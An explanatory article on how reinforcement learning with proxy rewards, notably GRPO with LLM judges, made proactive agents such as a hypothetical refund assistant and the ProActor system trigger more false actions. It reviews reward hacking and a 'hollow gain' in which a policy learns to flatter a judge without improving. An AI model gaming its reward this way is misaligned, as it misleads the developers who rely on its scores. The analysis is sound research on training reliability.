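# Proxy rewards in agent training: why a rewarded measure can improve while reliability worsens

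## What are a proxy reward and a reliability measure?

A proxy reward is a score that developers use to train an AI system when they cannot easily score what they want. A reliability measure records how often the system acts when it should not, or fails to act when it should. Developers hope that training on the proxy reward improves both the proxy score and reliability. In AI agents, which use a language model to take actions as well as write text, the proxy score sometimes improves while reliability gets worse.

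A hypothetical assistant monitors a retailer's customer calls and can start refunds by itself. Callers dislike waiting, so the developers reward the assistant for starting refunds early, ideally before anyone asks. After training, refunds start sooner, but the assistant also starts refunding people who only called to ask how to wash a jacket, and staff have to reverse the payments. Products of this kind exist. Amazon Web Services added refund-handling agents to its customer service software on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

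### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning uses scores to adjust a language model that already works. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe it as a loop in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The loop starts from the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. For the refund assistant, the situation is the call so far, and the outputs include starting a refund, drafting one but holding it back, and doing nothing. A rollout is a single attempt sampled from the policy. Rollouts from the same point in the same call can differ because the policy only assigns probabilities. A reward function gives each rollout a number, and an update adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The loop then repeats with the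 updated policy.

Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative to reinforcement learning, trains the model to imitate a fixed set of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning gives the model no correct answers and little besides scores for its own attempts, so errors that do not lower the score get no direct correction.

The update needs some standard of comparison, since a score of 0.6 could be good or bad depending on the situation. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to estimate what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares rollouts with each other. It samples a group of rollouts from the same prompt, scores them all, and gives each one an advantage:

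$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the scores in the group. Suppose a caller has just mentioned that the zip on a new jacket broke, and the policy produces four rollouts. The reward favours early action.

| Rollout | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a refund at once | 0.9 | +1.46 |
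| Drafts a refund and holds it back | 0.6 | +0.37 |
| Does nothing yet | 0.3 | −0.73 |
| Opens a change of address | 0.2 | −1.10 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.27. The update reinforces outputs with a positive advantage, suppresses those with a negative one, and changes little when the advantage is near zero (*ExTra*, 2026). So the assistant becomes more likely to start a refund immediately when a caller mentions a broken zip. GRPO limits this change in two ways. It clips the update, so moving an output's probability very far in a single step brings no extra benefit, and it penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

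Under this formula, if all four rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however good or bad the rollouts were. If all four are bad but their scores differ, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. *RLP* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to pretraining and scales the advantages a little differently, gives an example. Four samples start at a probability of 0.25 each and receive rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. After one update, the probability of the sample with a reward of −0.30 rises to 0.293, and that of the sample with −0.80 falls to 0.210.

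Researchers have made many changes around this core method since 2024. *OR Else* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, which applied the method to reasoning at larger scale, and DAPO, which changed clipping and sampling, partly to deal with groups that provide no training signal.

A program can score tasks with checkable results, such as a sum or code that has tests. For judgments a program can't make, such as whether a moment in a phone call was the right one for a refund, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores rollouts against written criteria. Its score serves as the reward. OpenPipe's *RULER*, for example, passes all the rollouts in a group to a judge model, which returns a number from 0 to 1 for each, and GRPO uses these scores directly. In the documentation's toy example, the task is to tell a joke about computers. The judge gives one joke 0.9, a flatter one 0.5, and a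 remark about why the sky is blue 0.1. Developers can replace the default criteria with their own, and they need no labelled data.

GRPO's updates depend on the gaps between scores within a group as well as their ranking. OpenPipe's argument that this approach suits GRPO because only the relative rankings matter is therefore only nearly right. Had the judge scored the four refund rollouts 0.9, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, the order would be the same, but the rollout that drafts a refund and holds it back would fall below the group's mean of 0.41, so the update would suppress it instead of reinforcing it. A judge that gives early action a very high score can therefore push the policy away from caution even while ranking caution second.

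### Why developers reward proxies

The retailer wants prompt refunds for the customers who should have them and none for anybody else. To score that directly, a person would have to read each call up to each turn, decide whether a refund was due at that moment, and then mark every rollout. There are far too many rollouts for this to be practical. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) used 5,647 dialogues of about 21 turns each to train an assistant to act early in customer conversations. At four rollouts per turn, a single pass through a set of that size produces nearly half a million rollouts. The policy also changes with every update and produces new rollouts, which would need new marks. Ding and colleagues considered it infeasible for people to label even the acceptable timings, and used a language model instead.

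Human preferences are also noisy and hard to observe, and qualities such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They write the true objective as $r^*$ and the proxy as $\tilde{r}$, and call the proxy misspecified when it does not preserve $r^*$'s ranking of outputs. This definition fits GRPO well because GRPO learns from comparisons. Suppose the caller with the broken zip wanted a replacement jacket. Then holding back the refund was better than starting it, but the proxy ranked starting it higher, so the update made the worse action more probable.

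Even a carefully made proxy gets some of these cases wrong. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 1,640 labelled examples to predict whether people would accept an agent's unasked offer of help. On 120 new examples, it matched the human judgment 91.67% of the time, so it was wrong about one in twelve. They used the model to grade agents. If a model with that error rate were used as a training reward, almost every batch would contain some wrong rewards, and errors in the same direction would add up.

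The rewarded measure is the proxy from which developers compute the reward. A side measure is a quantity that matters for reliability but that the reward leaves out or gives little weight. For the refund assistant, early action is the rewarded measure and the share of unwanted refunds is a side measure. These roles depend on the training run. If the developers rewarded the assistant for avoiding unwanted refunds and ignored speed, speed would become the side measure. Adding a penalty for unwanted refunds would not change the roles if the penalty were too small to affect which rollouts win.

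### Counting hits, misses and false triggers

Suppose testers review 1,000 moments in recorded calls and decide that a refund was due at 200 of them. They run the assistant on the same moments before and after training. The same arithmetic applies to any agent that has to decide whether to act.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit: a refund is due and the assistant starts it | 120 | 180 |
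| Miss: a refund is due and the assistant does not start it | 80 | 20 |
| False trigger: no refund is due and the assistant starts one | 40 | 120 |
| Correct silence: no refund is due and the assistant starts none | 760 | 680 |

Recall is the share of due refunds that the assistant starts, or hits divided by hits plus misses. It rises from 60% to 90%. Precision is the share of started refunds that were due, or hits divided by hits plus false triggers. It falls from 75% to 60%.

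Neither precision nor recall means much alone, because an agent that acts at every opportunity has perfect recall. Lu and colleagues observed something close to this on their test of 233 real-world events, where GPT-4o-mini reached 100% recall with 35% precision. It missed no need for help, but about two thirds of its offers were unwelcome.

The phrase "false trigger rate" is more ambiguous than recall or precision because it can refer to rates with three different denominators. Dividing by all triggers gives the chance that a refund is wrong once the assistant has started it. That rate rises from 25% (40 of 160) to 40% (120 of 300). It equals 100% minus precision, and Ding and colleagues call it the Fault Trigger Rate (FTR).

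Dividing by all predictions means the denominator also includes actions that the assistant drafts but holds back. If it drafts 500 refunds in each test, the rate rises from 8% to 24%. The assistant could lower this rate just by drafting more refunds and holding them back. If it drafted 1,000 and still started the same 120 wrong ones, the rate would be 12%, but customers would notice no difference.

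Dividing by the 800 moments when no refund was due gives the chance that an ordinary customer gets an unwanted one, which rises from 5% to 15%. Statisticians usually mean this by "false alarm rate". Lu and colleagues, however, report a "False-Alarm" figure that equals 100% minus precision, and they count any offer the user rejects as false, including unsuitable help for someone who did need help. Two papers can therefore report rates that have similar names but aren't comparable.

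All three versions get worse in the table, but they can also move in different directions. Suppose training had produced 180 hits and only 50 false triggers. The share of triggers that are false would fall from 25% to 22%, while the share of ordinary moments that bring an unwanted refund would rise from 5% to a little over 6%. Whether reliability improved would then depend on which denominator is used. FTR also depends on how often a refund is due. If one were due at only 50 of 1,000 moments, the untrained assistant, behaving as before, would produce about 30 hits and 48 false triggers, and its FTR would be 61% instead of 25%.

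### The pattern, and two failures that resemble it

Let $R$ be the rewarded measure and $S$ a side measure, both oriented so that higher is better. The pattern is present when, on the same test cases,

$$R_{\text{after}} > R_{\text{before}} \quad \text{and} \quad S_{\text{after}} < S_{\text{before}}.$$

In the table, $R$ is recall, which stands in for early action, and $S$ is precision. We compare a model with its own earlier state because a trained model that triggers falsely more often than a rival product may have done so before training too, in which case the difference would not be evidence about the reward. The differences also have to exceed the variation between repeated runs.

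The definition leaves open whether the agent is worse overall. Sixty more customers got a refund they were due and eighty more got one they were not, so the overall effect depends on how the benefit of the correct refunds compares with the harm of the incorrect ones. The pattern is therefore a weaker condition than reward hacking, which Wang and colleagues describe as training that shifts the policy towards outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the true objective.

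In a hollow gain, the score rises without any real improvement. Suppose an LLM judge gives higher marks to rollouts that describe themselves as prompt, and the policy comes to produce such descriptions while starting refunds no sooner than before. This differs from the refund case, where refunds do start sooner, but with false triggers. Because the training score rises in both cases, someone has to time the refunds on fresh calls to tell them apart.

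Training can also fail, leaving the rewarded measure flat or lower. In one run, Ding and colleagues rewarded the model for matching reference actions, but its score for matching them dropped by about 15%, and false triggers rose. When the rewarded measure and a side measure both get worse, that suggests the model got worse in general. It is poor evidence that the reward improved one thing while harming another.

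Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It goes back to a 1975 article on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to this law. It is not obvious that the law also applies to the refund assistant, because the name covers several distinct effects and the timing score may still be a good measure of timing after training.

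## What happened when a scheduling assistant was rewarded for acting early?

The ProActor experiments trained an agent quite like the hypothetical refund assistant. Ding and colleagues published them in July 2026 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained copies of one language model on different rewards and measured timing, accuracy and false triggers after each run. When the reward came from an LLM judge instructed to favour timely action, proactive timing (PT) rose by 57% on customer-service conversations, and the false trigger rate (FTR) rose by 247%. On mortgage calls, PT rose by 252% and FTR by 520%.

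The direction of these changes is easier to trust than their size. PT gives full credit to actions that come far too early, the paper describes FTR in more than one way, and some of its starting values conflict.

### The agent, the conversations and the labels

ProActor follows a conversation between a customer and a human professional. At each turn it lists actions from a fixed catalogue that might be useful, fills in any parameters the conversation has supplied, and gives each action a status. "Pending" means something is still missing. "Ready to trigger" means the software could run the action now, and "triggered" means the action has already run. The authors count the last two statuses as ready. They scored proposed actions on recorded conversations without running any, so a false trigger never changed what the customer said next.

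Ding and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. They stored its weights at 4-bit precision and trained only small added matrices, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) that takes fewer computing resources than training the full model. They used GRPO with four rollouts per turn, the low end of the four to eight that OpenPipe recommends for its judge, and scored each turn separately. They also tried scoring the dialogue as a whole, on 100 training dialogues. With the timing instructions in place, the timing score during training averaged 0.124 with whole-dialogue scoring and 0.276 with turn-by-turn scoring. The whole-dialogue run ended early because it ran out of memory as the context grew.

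The customer-service conversations come from the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (2021). It contains 10,042 conversations, in which agents had to follow company policies that sometimes conflicted with customers' requests. Ding and colleagues added labels, dropped the conversations whose labels fitted badly, and called the remaining 7,042 ABCD+. They kept 692 of these for testing. Their other dataset, Home Loan, is private and consists of 968 transcripts of phone calls between loan officers and clients, with 97 kept for testing. The calls involve 13 types of action and average 47 turns, more than twice as many as the ABCD+ conversations. Unlike ABCD+, Home Loan doesn't include a log of the actions that the human agents took.

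A language model, GPT-4.1-mini according to the configuration printed in the paper, labeled both datasets. It read the whole conversation, including later turns, and marked which actions would have been useful at each turn and when each became ready. The paper calls these labels "reference actions" rather than "ground truth" because other timings could also be valid.

The labelling model produced better labels when it could see later turns of the conversation. For the human agent's most common action, pulling up a customer's account, its miss rate fell from 45.5% to 1.3%. But this also means that a label at turn 5 can depend on something the customer says at turn 12, which the trained agent can't know yet.

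The reference labels can be checked against the actions that human agents took in the ABCD+ log. The reference had marked 87% of those actions ready by the turn when the agent took them. But across all 10,042 conversations, before filtering, 47% of the periods in which the reference marked an action ready were for actions that the human agent never took. The paper calls these phantom labels and treats them as noise. An agent that triggers a phantom action agrees with the reference, so the trigger does not count as false in FTR. Some of these actions may have been good ideas that the human agent didn't think of, but the log doesn't show which were good ideas and which were mistakes.

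### What the four measures count

Write $\hat{A}_t$ for the set of actions that the agent predicts at turn $t$. Action consistency (AC) is the average match between those predictions and the reference:

$$\text{AC}_t = \frac{1}{|\hat{A}_t|} \sum_{\hat{a} \in \hat{A}_t} m(\hat{a})$$

Here $m(\hat{a})$ is the share of parameters on which the prediction matches the reference action of the same name at that turn. A prediction with no reference action of the same name presumably scores zero, though the formula doesn't cover that case. A variant, Max AC, keeps only the best match at each turn. Neither measure depends on the status, so a prediction gets the same score whether the agent marks it pending or ready.

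Proactive timing is the share of predicted actions that come no later than the end of the period in which the reference has them ready:

$$\text{PT}_t = \frac{|\{\hat{a} \in \hat{A}_t : \text{the reference has } \hat{a} \text{ ready at turn } t \text{ or later}\}|}{|\hat{A}_t|}$$

As written, this formula never penalises an action for coming too early. If a refund becomes ready at turn 15, predicting it at turn 2 earns as much as predicting it at turn 15. PT penalises only late actions and actions that never become ready.

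The formula also gives credit to pending predictions, but the reported results suggest that the paper's code counts only those marked ready. PT is lower than the share of predictions marked ready in every row, which would be unlikely if pending predictions also counted.

That share is the ready action rate (RAR):

$$\text{RAR}_t = \frac{|\hat{A}_t^{\text{ready}}|}{|\hat{A}_t|}$$

The false trigger rate, in the main text's version, divides by the actions marked ready:

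$$\text{FTR}_t = \frac{|\{\hat{a} \in \hat{A}_t^{\text{ready}} : \hat{a} \text{ is absent from the reference}\}|}{|\hat{A}_t^{\text{ready}}|}$$

The printed formula needs some interpretation because it tests whether an action belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, which the paper defines as a set of turns. The paper explains elsewhere that FTR penalises predictions of "non-existent actions". A refund that the agent triggers thirteen turns early is therefore not a false trigger, because the reference contains that refund at a later turn.

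Suppose a caller says at turn 2 that a zip has broken. In the reference, "pull up account" is ready at turn 2, while the refund is pending until turn 15, when the caller turns down a replacement. The agent predicts both actions. It gets every parameter right for the account action and a quarter of them right for the refund. Only ready predictions count towards PT in the table.

| What the agent marks ready at turn 2 | AC | PT | FTR | RAR |
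|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account only, with the refund pending | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Account and refund | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Account, refund and an address change that the reference never lists | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Triggering the refund thirteen turns early doubles PT without worsening any other measure. This is the mistake one would most expect from an agent trained to act early, but none of the paper's measures would detect it. The reported rises in FTR count only actions that appear nowhere in the reference.

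### Which denominator?

The paper's definitions of FTR differ, including in their denominators. The main text divides by the actions marked ready, while an appendix uses FTR for a rate that counts only actions with the status "triggered" and divides by all predictions. Another appendix describes PT as the proportion of ready actions that will become valid, and FTR as the proportion that will not. Those two proportions would have to add up to 1, but the published PT and FTR values after training on the timing instructions add up to 0.31 on ABCD+, so that description can't be right for the published numbers.

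The other two remain possible, and they give quite different pictures. The relative changes imply that, before this run on ABCD+, FTR was about 0.020 and RAR about 0.19. Afterwards FTR was 0.071 and RAR 0.55. If FTR divides by ready actions, the share of triggers that were false rose from 2% to 7%. If it divides by all predictions, one has to divide again by RAR to get that share, and it rose only from about 11% to 13%. On Home Loan the same calculation gives either 0.6% to 3.6%, or 7.2% to 7.6%. (Dividing one average by another is only approximate, since the paper averages over turns.)

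So it's uncertain whether a typical trigger became much less reliable or barely changed. Either way, the agent produced more false triggers for each action it predicted, at least three and a half times as many on ABCD+ and six times as many on Home Loan.

### The rewards

The simplest rewards use one measure. One run trained on AC alone, another on Max AC alone.

A second family uses OpenPipe's LLM judge, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge model. The default criteria cover how well each rollout achieves its goal. Ding and colleagues added a timing rubric that gives bonus credit for marking an appropriate action ready at the earliest relevant turn, with a smaller bonus for longer delays. The rubric also deducts credit for false triggers, where a rollout wrongly marks an action ready, and for missed valid opportunities. However, the prompt template printed in the paper gives the judge the agent's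 instructions, the conversation at that turn and the competing rollouts, but no reference actions. The judge therefore had to identify false triggers from much the same information as the agent had.

A third kind adds the measures together with fixed weights:

$$R = \text{AC} + 0.05 \cdot \text{PT} - 0.01 \cdot \text{FTR}$$

The reward weights timing five times as heavily as false triggers, and both far less than AC. A rollout whose ready actions were all false would lose 0.01, which a slightly better match on one parameter could offset. But GRPO can amplify this small penalty because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four rollouts differ only in that one has the full 0.01 penalty, that rollout gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. The penalty is then as strong as any other training signal. Its effect becomes negligible only when the rollouts also differ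 in AC.

The remaining rewards change during training. One uses measures only and has three phases:

| Part of training | Reward |
|---|---|
| First third | 0.8 Max AC + 0.2 PT |
| Middle third | 0.6 AC + 0.3 PT − 0.1 FTR |
| Last third | 0.6 AC − 0.4 FTR |

The other, called Adaptive RULER, starts with AC or Max AC alone and gradually mixes in the judge with the timing rubric, usually up to a weight of 0.3. Additional versions kept the judge's weight fixed from the start.

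### What each reward did

The next table gives values on test conversations after training, with the relative change from before training in brackets. Each value is an average over the last four checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

| Dataset and reward | AC | PT | FTR | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD+, AC alone | 0.337 (−15%) | 0.180 (+1%) | 0.062 (+18%) | 0.415 (+18%) |
| ABCD+, judge with timing rubric | 0.426 (−48%) | 0.235 (+57%) | 0.071 (+247%) | 0.546 (+185%) |
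| ABCD+, fixed weights | 0.455 (0%) | 0.192 (+21%) | 0.050 (+54%) | 0.433 (+44%) |
| ABCD+, three phases | 0.354 (−20%) | 0.227 (+30%) | 0.114 (+257%) | 0.633 (+106%) |
| ABCD+, Max AC, then judge up to 0.3 | 0.431 (−5%) | 0.252 (+44%) | 0.109 (+190%) | 0.521 (+58%) |
| Home Loan, AC alone | 0.470 (+85%) | 0.026 (−25%) | 0.004 (−75%) | 0.061 (−54%) |
| Home Loan, judge with timing rubric | 0.206 (−38%) | 0.085 (+252%) | 0.036 (+520%) | 0.465 (+485%) |
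| Home Loan, fixed weights | 0.436 (+67%) | 0.021 (−29%) | 0.002 (−88%) | 0.048 (−60%) |
| Home Loan, three phases | 0.468 (+81%) | 0.028 (−32%) | 0.004 (−77%) | 0.065 (−59%) |
| Home Loan, Max AC, then judge up to 0.3 | 0.395 (+54%) | 0.050 (+105%) | 0.013 (+153%) | 0.156 (+52%) |

The judge with the timing rubric produces the pattern from Section 1 on both datasets, with one qualification. The rewarded measure is strictly the judge's score, but those scores are relative, so their average would be weak evidence of whether the agent had improved. PT, the paper's separate measure of what the rubric specifies, is the best available substitute.

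Training on AC alone had the opposite effect on Home Loan. The agent matched the reference much better and triggered falsely much less often, but its timing got worse. This is the same pattern, with AC as the rewarded measure and timing as the side measure. The effect was stronger with Max AC alone, where PT fell by 82% and the agent ended up marking fewer than 2% of its predictions ready. On ABCD+, training on AC alone failed to raise AC, as Section 1 mentioned.

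The run with the mixed reward on Home Loan is the most informative because both of the things it rewarded improved. AC rose by 54% and PT by 105%, while FTR rose by 153%. A general decline in the model can't explain that combination, though it might explain the result for the timing rubric alone, where AC fell. A similar run that used plain AC in place of Max AC raised AC by 51% and PT by 44%, while FTR fell by 17%. Better timing therefore doesn't always bring more false triggers, at least by the paper's measures.

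The three-phase reward's results are harder to explain. Its last phase drops the timing bonus and gives false triggers a weight of 0.4, and the reported checkpoints presumably come from that phase. Yet it produced the highest FTR of any reward on the full ABCD+ set, 0.114, while on Home Loan the same formula cut FTR by 77%. Penalizing false triggers evidently doesn't guarantee a low FTR, and the dataset makes a large difference. I would not put much weight on any explanation based on only two datasets.

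The wording of the judge's rubric seems to have made little difference. On a small version of ABCD+, with 100 training dialogues and 50 test dialogues, the authors compared the timing rubric with OpenPipe's default criteria, which don't cover timing or false triggers. PT ended at 0.232 with both. FTR ended at 0.102 with the default and 0.107 with the timing rubric, a difference well within the variation between checkpoints. So the timing rubric's bonus for early action may not be what raised false triggers, and its instruction to penalise false positives didn't lower FTR.

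Replacing the judge model also changed little. With GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash or Claude-Opus-4.6 as the judge for the mixed reward, again on the small set, PT ended between 0.169 and 0.190 and FTR between 0.047 and 0.057. This removes the worry that the agent merely learned GPT-4.1-mini's habits because that model supplied both the labels and the reward.

### Turning up the judge's weight

Home Loan also has a series of runs that vary only the balance between AC and the judge. The reward ranges from AC alone at a weight of 0 to the judge alone at a weight of 1. The series is better evidence than any single run because a steady response to a steady change is unlikely to be chance. The last column divides the increase in FTR by the increase in PT at each step.

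| Judge's weight | AC | PT | FTR | RAR | Extra FTR per unit of extra PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.470 | 0.0264 | 0.0041 | 0.061 | |
| 0.3 | 0.442 | 0.0492 | 0.0107 | 0.173 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.0613 | 0.0154 | 0.224 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.358 | 0.0720 | 0.0181 | 0.293 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.0846 | 0.0355 | 0.465 | 1.38 |

PT, FTR and RAR rise at every step, while AC falls. Up to a weight of 0.75, FTR rises by a quarter to two fifths of a point for each percentage point gained in PT. In the last step, it rises by about 1.4 points for each point of PT. AC also drops most sharply in that step, from 0.358 to 0.206, so the last quarter of the AC reward seems to have been restraining the agent.

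The evidence for the jump in FTR per point of PT is weaker than the evidence for the general trend. Between weights of 0.75 and 1, PT rises by only 0.0126, and its standard deviation across checkpoints is about 0.010 at both weights, so the ratio is very uncertain. The rise in FTR itself, 0.0174, is about twice the combined standard deviation. A parallel series that mixes the judge with Max AC shows no such jump at the end, with FTR rising by 0.73 and 0.67 points per point of PT in the last two steps.

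The interpretation again depends on FTR's denominator. FTR divided by RAR stays nearly flat along the series, at 6.7%, 6.2%, 6.9%, 6.2% and 7.6%. If the reported FTR divides by all predictions, the agent triggered far more often as the judge's weight rose, but about the same small share of its triggers was false throughout. If it divides by ready actions, the share of triggers that were false rose almost ninefold.

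Ding and colleagues ran a related test with five runs at each setting. They raised the maximum weight of a gradually introduced judge and measured how fast each quantity changed per training step. The rates of change in PT, FTR and RAR grew roughly in proportion to the judge's weight, while the rate for AC moved the other way. The team describes the weight as a speed control for timing, but raising it also made false triggers increase faster.

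### Numbers that don't agree

Two contradictions limit how far the percentages can be trusted. The first is in the small ABCD+ experiment. The written analysis gives the timing rubric the lowest FTR of all the rewards, 0.0106, but the full results table gives it the highest, 0.1068. The AC values also differ (0.554 in the text and 0.385 in the table), as do the PT values (0.155 and 0.232), so the text probably describes a different run rather than misplacing a decimal point. The paper's claim that more training data moderately raised FTR, from 0.010 to 0.071, depends on the figure in the text. If the table's figure is used instead, FTR fell with more data.

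The second problem concerns the values before training. The paper reports that AC fell by 48% to 0.426 under the timing rubric on ABCD+, which implies a starting value of about 0.82. But its main comparison gives the untrained model an AC of 0.423 at best, and the other full-scale ABCD+ runs imply starting values between 0.40 and 0.45. The 48% fall is therefore doubtful, and AC may not have changed at all.

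The other changes from the main comparison are worth recomputing because the pattern on ABCD+ depends on which untrained agent is the baseline. The judge prompt shows rollouts that reason before they act, so the closest match is the untrained model prompted to reason first. Against that baseline, PT rose by 27% and FTR by 131%, about half the published changes. Against the untrained model without reasoning, PT rose by 5% and FTR fell by 8%.

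Home Loan's starting values vary as well. All the runs began with the same model, yet the published changes imply starting FTRs between about 0.005 and 0.025. The timing rubric's 520% rise is measured from a low one, 0.0057. Measured from the AC-alone run's starting value of 0.016, the rise would still be large, at 117%. The mixed reward's 153% rise would become a fall, because its final FTR was 0.013. Comparing final values avoids this problem. The final FTR was 0.0355 with the judge alone and 0.0041 with AC alone.

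The study's design also limits its findings. Ding and colleagues trained one base model, at one size, with one set of compression and LoRA settings. The spreads they report for trained models come from checkpoints, which resemble each other more than independent runs would, so the spreads probably understate the uncertainty. No person labelled the earliest turn at which each action was appropriate. The paper describes a procedure for collecting these and other human labels but reports no results from it. Timing labels would show how many of the apparently well-timed triggers came too soon.

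### Other assistants that learned when to act

Two experiments on related tasks make it less likely that ProActor's result is a quirk of one model or one labelling method. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to decide whether to speak or stay silent at each turn of a group conversation between two to six people. They first trained models to imitate examples from a synthetic dataset, but these models missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken. Reinforcement learning with a reward that targeted these misses cut the miss rate from 0.521 to between 0.186 and 0.218, but the rate of false interruptions rose from 0.044 to between 0.195 and 0.227.

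Only about one turn in seven in the dataset calls for the assistant to speak. If the false interruption rate is the share of the other turns at which it speaks anyway, then unwarranted remarks rose from a little over a third of everything the assistant said to more than 60%. Unlike ProActor's timing rubric, this reward deliberately set unequal penalties for misses and interruptions. The developers wanted to make the assistant less timid, and the reward had that effect.

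*SHUSH* (Liang, Homsi and Datta, 2026) studied MMDuet2, a model that watches video and decides when to comment. Most of its reward depends on how good its answer is during each relevant event and how early it comes. The number of replies hardly affects the reward. A reply outside any event reduces the reward by 0.5 divided by the number of turns outside events, while a perfect answer adds 2.625 divided by the number of events. In a video with two events and 100 turns outside them, the penalty is 0.005 and a perfect answer adds 1.31, so a reply raises the expected reward if it has even a 0.4% chance of being a perfect answer to an event.

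On one test set, MMDuet2 gave 6,961 replies for 1,723 moments that called for one, and only 16% of the replies matched such a moment. Liang and colleagues trained a model by the same recipe but with a reward that lowers the score for every unmatched reply. Precision doubled to 32%, and recall fell from 65% to 52%. They compared only the two rewards and didn't measure MMDuet2 before its own training. They also had to rebuild the starting model because the original isn't public. On a set of first-person videos, however, MMDuet2 replied too rarely, only about once for every two expected answers, and the new reward made the model reply more often.

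## Was the rise in false triggers an acceptable price?

Ding and colleagues argue that the rise in false triggers was acceptable. They accept that the trained agent has a higher FTR than more cautious models, but an agent can avoid false triggers by never triggering anything. On Home Loan, GPT-5.1 with a prompt to reason before acting had an FTR of 0.0003, but it marked only 3% of its predictions ready, and its PT was 0.019. Supervised fine-tuning of all of Qwen's weights had a similar result on ABCD+. The fine-tuned model had the highest AC in the comparison, 0.482, and an FTR of 0.003. But its PT was 0.114, lower than the 0.184 of the untrained model with reasoning. A retailer using an agent like this would have few mistaken refunds to reverse but would leave many customers waiting.

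Lu and colleagues found something similar when they tried to make GPT-4o more careful. They let it draft an offer of help, gave it feedback from their model of whether people would accept the offer, and let it revise the draft. The share of unwelcome offers fell from 52% to 45%, but recall fell from 98% to 57%, because models tended to make no offer after the feedback.

Ding and colleagues therefore propose judging an agent by its "net proactive value", its correct actions minus its false ones, weighted by the harm they do. They also argue that the trained agent doesn't trigger excessively. It marks an average of 0.96 actions ready per turn on ABCD+ and 0.65 on Home Loan, and at least three quarters of turns have no more than one. In their view, FTR rose because the agent acts on more of the real opportunities, and the extra mistakes are a limited downside of that.

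The point about near-zero FTR is a good one. The count per turn is much weaker evidence, and the paper never calculates net value.

### What one action per turn leaves out

An agent that started one unneeded refund every turn would also average one action per turn. The count limits how many mistakes the agent can make, but it doesn't measure whether the actions were right.

It isn't obviously a low number either. The ABCD+ figures cover 4,533 turns, less than a third of what 692 test conversations of average length would contain, and the paper doesn't explain how these turns were selected. The agent made about 6.3 ready marks per conversation even if it marked nothing ready at any other turn, while the human agents took about 3.6 actions. Some of the difference may be repetition, since the agent can mark the same action ready at several turns.

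If FTR divides by all predictions, the published rates imply that most of the additional predictions marked ready were neither well timed nor false. On ABCD+, the model trained on the timing rubric marked 27 more of every 100 predictions ready than the untrained Qwen model that reasons first. About 5 of the 27 were well timed, about 4 were false, and the other 18 were neither. On Home Loan, the increase was 43 per 100, with 8 well timed, between 3 and 4 false, and about 32 neither.

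Some ready marks are neither well timed nor false. By the paper's definitions, these marks are for actions that the reference contains but whose ready period has already ended, assuming that PT counts only ready predictions, as the results suggest. Many may be harmless, because "ready" includes the status "triggered", and the agent may only be recording that a refund has gone through. Others could be second refunds. Either way, most of the increase in activity did not come from the agent acting at more of the right moments.

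### Calculating the net value

Let $c$ be the cost of a false trigger, measured in well-timed actions. If $c = 2$, one unwanted refund cancels the benefit of two prompt ones. The net value per prediction is then

$$V = \text{PT} - c \cdot \text{FTR}$$

and training pays if $c$ is below the break-even cost

$$c^* = \frac{\text{PT}_{\text{trained}} - \text{PT}_{\text{other}}}{\text{FTR}_{\text{trained}} - \text{FTR}_{\text{other}}}.$$

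This formula assumes that PT and FTR have the same denominator. If the denominator of FTR is ready actions only, FTR must be multiplied by RAR before subtracting, as the last column of the table does approximately. The trained model is the one that learned from the judge with the timing rubric.

| Trained model compared with | Gain in PT | Rise in FTR | Break-even cost | Break-even cost if FTR divides by ready actions |
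|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD+: untrained Qwen, with reasoning | 0.0505 | 0.0401 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ABCD+: Gemini-2.5-flash, no reasoning | 0.0214 | 0.0309 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Home Loan: untrained Qwen, with reasoning | 0.0809 | 0.0349 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Home Loan: Gemini-2.5-flash, with reasoning | 0.0089 | 0.0354 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The trained model is better than its untrained version on ABCD+ if a false trigger does less harm than about 1.3 well-timed actions do good, and on Home Loan if it does less harm than about 2.3 do good. These limits are fairly easy to meet for an agent that only makes suggestions, but would be hard to meet for one that moves money.

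These figures are rough because PT on ABCD+ has a standard deviation of 0.02 across checkpoints, enough to move the first break-even value anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.8. The formula also has no penalty for late ready marks. If each late mark subtracted more than about 0.29 of the value of a well-timed action on ABCD+, or 0.26 on Home Loan, training would have lowered the net value even with no penalty for false triggers.

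Gemini's result on Home Loan is the main problem for the view that the rise in false triggers was acceptable. With no training on the task, Gemini reached a PT of 0.0757 with an FTR of 0.0001. It also marked 24% of its predictions ready, so it didn't get its low FTR by doing nothing. The trained model had a PT of 0.0846, less than one standard deviation higher, and an FTR of 0.0355. The trained model is the better choice only if a false trigger does less than a quarter as much harm as a well-timed action does good.

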